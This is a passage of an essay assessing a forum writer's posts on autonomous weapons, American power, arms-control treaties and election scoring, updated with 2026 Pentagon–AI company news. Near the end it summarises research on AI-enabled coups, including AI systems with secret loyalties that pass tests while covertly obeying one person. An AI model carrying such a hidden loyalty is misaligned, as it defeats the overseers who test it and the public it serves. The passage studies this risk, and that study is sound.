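Kbog then compared the countries' values. Americans score high on "self-expression" in the World Values Survey, which includes tolerance and demand for political participation, while China and Russia score low. China and Russia also have worse animal welfare ratings than the United States, though India and Brazil have better ones. Kbog also counted the popularity of effective altruism, which exists mainly in the West, as a possible sign of good values. This is odd evidence, because the movement began in the West and had had little time to spread.

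Kbog was neutral between China and the West on technology. Kbog thought that China's pragmatic support for research usually brings faster progress, while the harsher public oversight common in the West usually brings better safety, and could not say which was preferable for machine learning or genetic engineering. This is in tension with the weapons post, which treats Western public pressure on military AI mostly as a drawback, even though some of that pressure is the same oversight that kbog credits here with making technology safer.

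The remaining factors mostly favour the United States. Democracies rarely fight one another, and Western countries had lower tariffs than China, Russia, India or Brazil, although the steep US tariff increases in 2025 weaken that point. Kbog also argued that a world with fewer competing powers is safer, and that American strength holds the Western countries together as one bloc. The safety claim again comes from the Armstrong model. But in the simplest version of that model, the risk depends on the number of teams multiplied by their enmity, so merging four countries into two blocs doesn't reduce the risk if the blocs are twice as hostile to each other as the countries were.

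Kbog counted the West's wealth as a point against it, because an extra dollar does more good in a poorer country. Kbog then wrote that people whose attitudes fall below common Western standards of tolerance are "less deserving of wealth and prosperity", and put Russia, China, India and many other countries in Asia and Africa in that group. A commenter called this "ethnocentric or parochial" and at odds with the usual view in effective altruism that everyone's welfare counts equally. Kbog denied both charges but declined to defend the view at length, saying it might be a bad one to spread "compared to pure neutrality".

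The objection is a good one. Kbog conceded that the measure of tolerance partly reflects governments, and it makes little sense to judge people by governments they cannot vote out. The case for American power doesn't need the remark, since the arguments about democracy, deterrence and values are just as strong without it. Kbog concluded that raising US power is comparable in long-run value to improving US policy, and that neither should always come first.

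Kbog became more favourable to Western interventions over time. In *On AI Weapons*, kbog wrote that stability operations, the long campaigns that follow an invasion, are good "at least half the time". Kbog's evidence included Afghan surveys from 2006, 2007 and 2009, in which most people supported the presence of foreign troops, and the growth of ISIL after American forces left Iraq in 2011. Tommaso answered that ISIL could not have grown if nobody had destabilised Iraq, and that after twenty years of war and 38,000 civilian deaths the Taliban still held half of Afghanistan. Kbog replied that Iraq under Saddam Hussein might have ended up like Syria, and that the later policy platform took "a more positive stance" because kbog's views had shifted.

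The Taliban took the rest of Afghanistan in August 2021, as American forces left. That fits both kbog's belief that foreign troops had been holding the Taliban back and Tommaso's doubt that two decades of fighting had built much. In the strategic power post, kbog also suggested that Russia's belligerence "may be coming to a halt". Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 showed that this was wrong, but it also strengthened kbog's case for deterring Russia.

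### The Pentagon and the AI companies

Kbog was right that armies would get their AI from industry. OpenAI dropped its ban on military use in early 2024. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes an intimate relationship between the military and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, based on records that The Intercept sued to obtain. *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that on 1 May 2026 the Pentagon named eight companies, including Google, in agreements on using AI in classified networks.

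Google's return suggests that employee protest, which worried kbog, has lost much of its influence. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner recounts fighting the company's Pentagon deal from the inside and failing. Turner still accepts part of kbog's premise, arguing that Google could work with Western democracies to "beat China" without giving in to every demand from President Trump. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, reported in October that a research engineer, Sofia Liguori, also resigned over military contracts.

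Anthropic held out for longer, and over the weapons kbog wrote about. Its contracts allowed many national security uses of Claude but prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the dispute from a court opinion. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI contracts permit "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and the company refused. On 3 March he declared Claude a supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered Claude removed within 180 days.

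The courts have split. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one of two designations (ABC News, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other 2–1. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and Morse expects the full court to grant it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

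This dispute counts against kbog's hope that military customers would raise safety standards. Anthropic's stated reason for the weapons limit was that AI is not yet reliable enough, and its customer responded by blacklisting the company. The Pentagon may still test its weapons strictly, but Simmons-Edler and colleagues doubt that current rules ensure this. For example, the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons calls for review after a "substantial" update to a model but doesn't define the term. They are more hopeful about nonbinding British guidance from 2024, which proposes certification and outside audits.

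The dispute also complicates the claim that squeamish Westerners weaken their own side. Anthropic was willing to keep supplying Claude for other military work, but the Pentagon chose to remove it.

Military demand is growing. On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to advance the use of autonomous and robotic systems across the services (Trevithick 2026, *Vision For New Autonomous Warfare Command Laid Out By Pentagon*). A memo of 30 November sets 1 October 2027 as the command's start date. Vincent (2026) notes in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that such a command needs authorisation from Congress, but the memo's two signatories wrote that Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't pass legislation. They want large numbers of cheap unmanned systems.

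A race to build cheap drones isn't necessarily a race to AGI. In *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) give the example of the V-Bat, a drone that can fly in autonomous swarms. Its onboard AI needs a chip that performs 100 trillion operations a second, while American export controls at the time began at 4,800 trillion. This supports Sharkey's distinction, and kbog's view that weapons add little to the pressure for AGI. The classified-network agreements have a closer link to AGI, because they make armies customers of the companies that build the most advanced models.

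Kbog's comparison with cruise liners has held up less well. It works only if military and civilian AI are as separate as warships and passenger ships, but Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that the gap is unusually small in AI. Governments that see civilian research as a military asset may limit what researchers publish and where they travel. In their 2024 paper, they cite American visa bans on some Chinese researchers and the case of Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist whom the United States expelled early in the Cold War and who later led China's rocket programme.

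## What the posts say effective altruists should work on

### A treaty or a campaign

Kbog advised opponents of autonomous weapons to seek a treaty, which would bind China and Russia too, as the least harmful option, instead of campaigning among the Western public. But kbog didn't expect much from treaties either. In both weapons posts, kbog called the research on arms control mixed and wrote that limits seem to work only when the weapons aren't vital to national security. If states need autonomous weapons to feel safe from each other, campaigning is unlikely to stop them.

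Tommaso gave one reason for the poor record, citing a 2020 study in the *American Political Science Review*. States can't trust an arms control agreement without intrusive inspections, but the inspectors might learn things that would help their own side in a war. Autonomy makes verification harder because either a remote pilot or onboard software can fly the same drone. Inspectors would have to examine the code, and an army could change it after they left.

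In a comment on kbog's 2017 post, Lee Sharkey had offered a more hopeful precedent, the Cold War agreement not to build comprehensive defences against ballistic missiles. Each superpower accepted some vulnerability to make war less likely. Missile defence mattered a great deal to both, and the treaty lasted from 1972 until the United States withdrew in 2002, so kbog's rule has at least one large exception. Unlike software, though, big radars and missile sites were visible to satellites.

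### The exchange with the Future of Life Institute

In 2020, FLI's Anthony Aguirre argued that a treaty on autonomous weapons would be worth having even for people who care mainly about AGI. He said that governing either technology means persuading rival states to give up a race, despite military secrecy and systems that nobody can fully predict. Bodies already working on AI rules, such as the OECD, deliberately leave out military questions to make agreement easier, so they get no practice at the hardest part. Aguirre considered autonomous weapons the easiest place to start because most AI researchers oppose them, the public dislikes them, and few companies were making money from them yet.

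Kbog answered that the world needs to prepare for developing AGI safely, and that banning the weapons would lose a chance to practise. Kbog also doubted that anyone had learned much about coordinating on AGI from the Ottawa Treaty, which bans anti-personnel landmines, and thought civilian AI or supercomputing would be easier subjects for an agreement. Aguirre replied that a ban on every autonomous weapon was very unlikely, so plenty would remain to practise on, and that the Biological Weapons Convention was a closer parallel than Ottawa. Aguirre also argued that an agreement on something militaries don't care about would prove little, and has the stronger argument on that point. Kbog's best reply was that the weapons only looked easy to regulate in 2020, and that this would change "in proportion to their battlefield utility".

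Aguirre also classed some autonomous weapons as weapons of mass destruction, which he defined as weapons that let one person kill many people without an army. Aguirre supposed that a small armed drone could cost $100 to mass-produce. If half of them fail, each death costs $200, and doubling that to cover delivery gives $400. Killing 100,000 people would then cost $40 million, and the drones might fit in a shipping container. Unlike a nuclear bomb, they would leave the city standing and could pick out victims by ethnicity or clothing, which Aguirre thought would make people more willing to use them.

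Kbog thought such a drone attack would be much harder. Drones costing $100 had a range of only about 100 metres, and those that could fly 1–8 km cost hundreds or thousands of dollars. At 20 km/h, a swarm released from one container would take half an hour to reach people 10 km away, and the noise of the explosions would have alerted them by then. Hundreds of thousands of armed drones would also be too large an industrial order for any terrorist group. Aguirre agreed that small states were the greater danger, but pointed out that they can buy weapons from exporters such as China and Turkey, and that weapons leak from states to armed groups.

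In the 2019 post, kbog had already played down the risk of terrorism. Kbog argued that someone planning a single murder would do better to pilot the drone themselves, and thought insurgents were unlikely to get military targeting programs because they don't generally use pirated military software. Terrorists could adapt civilian technology, but a ban on military weapons would do little to prevent that. This last point is hard to rebut, and it applies to any treaty that covers only armies.

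Costs have since moved towards Aguirre's figure. Founders Pledge's *What happens when war gets automated?*, a 2026 article from a charity that advises donors, puts the cost of killing a Russian soldier with Ukrainian drones at around $1,000. That figure comes from a battlefield with trained crews and mostly piloted drones, so it is weak evidence about whether one person could cheaply attack a city. Forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 75% chance that autonomous drones will kill more than 50 people outside a military conflict before 2035.

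The exchange about nuclear war weakened kbog's case more. Aguirre noticed that when autonomous weapons fight each other, a commander wants to predict what the machine will do, but an enemy who can predict it can exploit it. Armies would therefore have a reason to build machines that act unpredictably and too fast for people to intervene. Suppose that replacing soldiers with machines saves *N* lives in a war but raises the chance of nuclear war by *p*, and that a nuclear war kills *M* people. The machines increase expected deaths if *p* × *M* is greater than *N*. If *N* is 50,000 and *M* is 4 billion, they do so when *p* is above 1 in 80,000.

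Kbog's estimate of the lives saved was larger. Wars involving states were killing about 87,000 people a year, so a 25% cut would save some 650,000 lives over three decades. But kbog also suggested, as middle values, that a nuclear war would kill 4 billion people and had a 10% chance of happening over the next few decades, which gives 400 million expected deaths. On those numbers, if autonomous weapons raised the chance of nuclear war from 10% to just 10.016% or so, that would cancel out the 650,000 lives saved. Kbog accepted that the nuclear risk now looked "much more important than some of these direct impacts".

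Nobody can measure a change that small, and it could be in the opposite direction, since kbog still thought clashes between machines were less likely to escalate. But it means the civilian casualty ratios, which take up so much of the 2019 post, matter far less than whether the weapons make nuclear war slightly more or less likely.

Aguirre and kbog both wanted an agreement between states rather than unilateral disarmament. Aguirre thought campaigners had to stigmatise the weapons first, because a government that won't call a weapon wrong is unlikely to negotiate it away. Kbog replied that stigma in English-speaking countries would reduce those countries' leverage over their rivals. Some weapons are bad enough to give up unilaterally, but kbog thought others were worth giving up only under a treaty.

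### Donors and the UN talks

Two years later, Ruhl (2022), in *Risks from autonomous weapon systems and military AI*, agreed with Aguirre about the danger and with kbog about the ban. Founders Pledge's *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report*, which gives donors the same advice, warns that the weapons could make great power war, nuclear war and an unsafe race to AGI more likely. Few people study these strategic risks because the largest campaign groups concentrate on humanitarian harm. Ruhl thought other remedies were more achievable than a binding ban, and that donors should fund research and confidence-building measures, modest steps such as hotlines that make rivals less likely to misread each other. Ruhl also preferred talks among the states most likely to build the weapons, perhaps starting with just two, over talks that include every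 state.

Founders Pledge later funded dialogues on AI between Americans and Chinese, and Presidents Biden and Xi afterwards publicly committed to keeping people in control of nuclear launches. This is the kind of result Ruhl wanted, though the sequence doesn't show that the dialogues caused the commitment.

Talks among all states have gone more slowly. On 21 November 2026, after more than ten years of discussion, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to develop new rules within two years. Farge (2026) reports in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* that around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The agreement does not settle whether the rules will be binding. Any of the 128 parties can block a text, and some observers think states should be ready to negotiate elsewhere.

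Campaigners took that route with landmines, and the results give some support to kbog's doubts. The United States, Russia and China never joined the Ottawa Treaty, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the Baltic states moved to leave it because they feared Russia.

The Geneva outcome fits kbog's prediction that the weapons would become harder to regulate as they became more useful. It fits less well with kbog's fear that campaigning would disarm the West first, because the US government was still resisting binding rules after a decade of open letters and films.

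### Who commands the weapons at home

In the comments on the 2017 post, Geoffrey Miller raised the question of domestic control by imagining a leader who loses an election but keeps the launch codes. In his scenario, human soldiers and secret service agents, who have learned to respect elections, would escort the loser out of the White House, but a robot army would remove the agents instead. Miller considered giving every citizen a cryptographic key so that the public could vote on what the weapons do, but saw that a majority could then turn them on a minority. Bogosian replied that machines able to lead large formations would need something like human intelligence, so people could demand that they have "a decent moral compass". Another commenter pointed out that many narrow machines could do an army's work together without general intelligence. Bogosian thought it might be easier to give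 narrow machines ethical rules.

Sharkey had predicted that governments would be able to crush all dissent easily. Bogosian answered that rebels are already outgunned, that police seldom need lethal force against protesters, and that a government fighting a rebellion mainly needs information and legitimacy, which robots are bad at getting. Bogosian also thought that most violent resistance in history had been unjustified and that peaceful resistance works better.

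A commenter who had read Erica Chenoweth, a political scientist who studies civil resistance, pointed out that peaceful resistance movements often win by persuading members of the regime to defect, and that robots are much harder to persuade. Someone else similarly noted that several people have to operate and maintain an F-15, so a ruler who wants to use one needs all of them to cooperate.

By November 2019 kbog accepted that this was "a real issue". Kbog cited Sudan and Armenia, where soldiers had broken with their governments, and Bolivia, where the police and army had made President Evo Morales step down days before. However, soldiers who can refuse to obey a ruler can also seize power, as Sudan's generals did in 2021.

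Kbog still found only weak reasons to think that the weapons would make governments more secure. Rebels might get AI of their own, and using machines against the public could provoke a backlash. Automation could also leave a regime with fewer defenders, since a government can send an air defence gun's crew to guard the palace but can't send an automatic gun to face a crowd. Kbog did worry that the weapons might obey unlawful orders. Voters in a democracy might insist on weapons that refuse such orders, but an autocrat could leave that safeguard out.

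Kbog was more optimistic about democide, the deliberate killing of unarmed people by a government. Machines might carry out a murderous order without question, but kbog thought the people who carried out the worst mass killings had seldom objected either, and machines wouldn't rape or take revenge. In many smaller massacres, the killers act on their own prejudices, sometimes against the state's wishes, so tighter central control would help. Kbog therefore expected states with autonomous weapons to be "a bit less democidal", but admitted to having no special knowledge of the history. Kbog didn't consider how many killers a government needs. A regime that can find a few hundred willing people, but not a hundred thousand, would gain a lot from machines.

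For the time being, kbog supported a rule that autonomous weapons must refuse to target the country's own people "no matter what". Kbog thought this feasible because even the idea of facial recognition in American policing was controversial. The rule would deprive Miller's defeated president of an army as long as it stayed in the software, but a leader who controls the programmers could have them remove it. A machine also can't easily tell who belongs to its own country, especially in a civil war. Aguirre adds that weapons that can refuse orders may become impossible to control, while weapons without that ability remove an existing barrier to atrocities.

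An early commenter on the 2019 post thought kbog had underestimated the harm if autocrats got the weapons, partly because decent but weak governments couldn't afford enough of them to benefit. Kbog replied that bad but weak governments couldn't afford them either, but conceded that liberal states would be less willing to use the weapons for policing, so the added stability would "disproportionately accrue to bad regimes". This concession undermines kbog's estimate that good and bad domestic effects were equally likely. The rule about a country's own people doesn't solve the problem, because the governments most likely to adopt it are the least likely to need it. A commenter on Aguirre's essay thought that more stable autocracies might be among the weapons' most troubling effects, since a lasting worldwide dictatorship could be as bad as the catastrophes effective altruists usually worry about.

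Later research covers much more than weapons. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) start from the same observation as kbog's critics, that people who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate and AI could replace those people. They worry about AI systems that are openly loyal to one person, systems with secret loyalties, and small groups with exclusive access to the most capable AI. A secret loyalty would defeat kbog's rule, because a weapon could pass every test and still secretly obey someone else. They also consider that leaders of AI companies might seize power, while kbog considered mainly governments and rebels. Their work suggests that kbog was right to change position between 2017 and 2019.

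### Elections and the policy platform

Kbog's other practical advice was about whom to elect. The February 2019 draft of the Candidate Scoring System gave the issues combined 1.8 times as much weight as a candidate's qualifications. Kbog calculated the weight of one issue, animal farming, from the number of farm animals in the United States.

*Candidate Scoring System, Third Release* turned the ratings into advice in two steps. It first gave each candidate a presidency score, for how good a president they would make, and then a nomination score, for how much their winning the primary would change the expected result of the election. In a made-up example, a candidate worth 10 points has an even chance of beating an opponent worth −10, so the expected result is 0. If the party would otherwise nominate someone worth 4 points with the same chance of winning, the expected result without the first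 candidate is −3, so that candidate's nomination score is 3.

AI was hard to fit into this because candidates said so little about it. Under Bluefalcon's proposal, a proxy such as the risk of an arms race with China would count for somewhat less than a direct vote on dangerous AI. Kbog first wanted to review the literature on existential risk to see whether it could support regular judgements on current policy. Another commenter, Milan Griffes, noticed that kbog had asked readers to concentrate on issues that already had high weights, which would make mistakes in the weights hard to find. An issue such as AI, which started with little or no weight, could easily stay there. Kbog promised to read everything unless the thread became unwieldy.

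The topic weights strongly affected the candidate rankings. The third release backed John Delaney and recommended Cory Booker to people who cared more about qualifications than about long-run issues. Yang caught up with Booker in the fifth after kbog found that the old method gave animals too much weight because it ignored the effects of American policy on people abroad. Kbog had also reduced the weight of work experience after a small survey of effective altruists, and cut the weight of the whole long-run category from 5 to 4. Kbog called the topic weights "the most uncertain and sensitive parts" of the report.

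By November 2019 Yang, the candidate best known for talking about automation, had fallen back in kbog's assessment. Kbog had given less weight to domestic technology policy and more to international relations, as a way of reducing existential risk. This change was close to Bluefalcon's idea, and it hurt Yang. By the midterm elections of November 2026, candidates of both parties were campaigning on AI, but *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (WilmerHale, 2026) lists their subjects as job losses, utility bills and children's use of chatbots, not catastrophic risk.

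Some readers objected to doing this in the name of effective altruism. One commenter, mirgee, liked that the movement was mostly apolitical and didn't want it to seem to have official positions on poorly studied topics. Kbog promised to present the scores as "An EA Project rather than The EA Position". By November 2019 kbog was recommending the scores to effective altruists and people close to the movement. Kbog did not yet recommend them for mass outreach, fearing that readers who found mistakes would turn against EA and its work on global poverty.

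A year later, Jonas Vollmer wrote that kbog's policy platform looked like an interesting project. The comment scored 29 points, not far below kbog's post, which scored 38.
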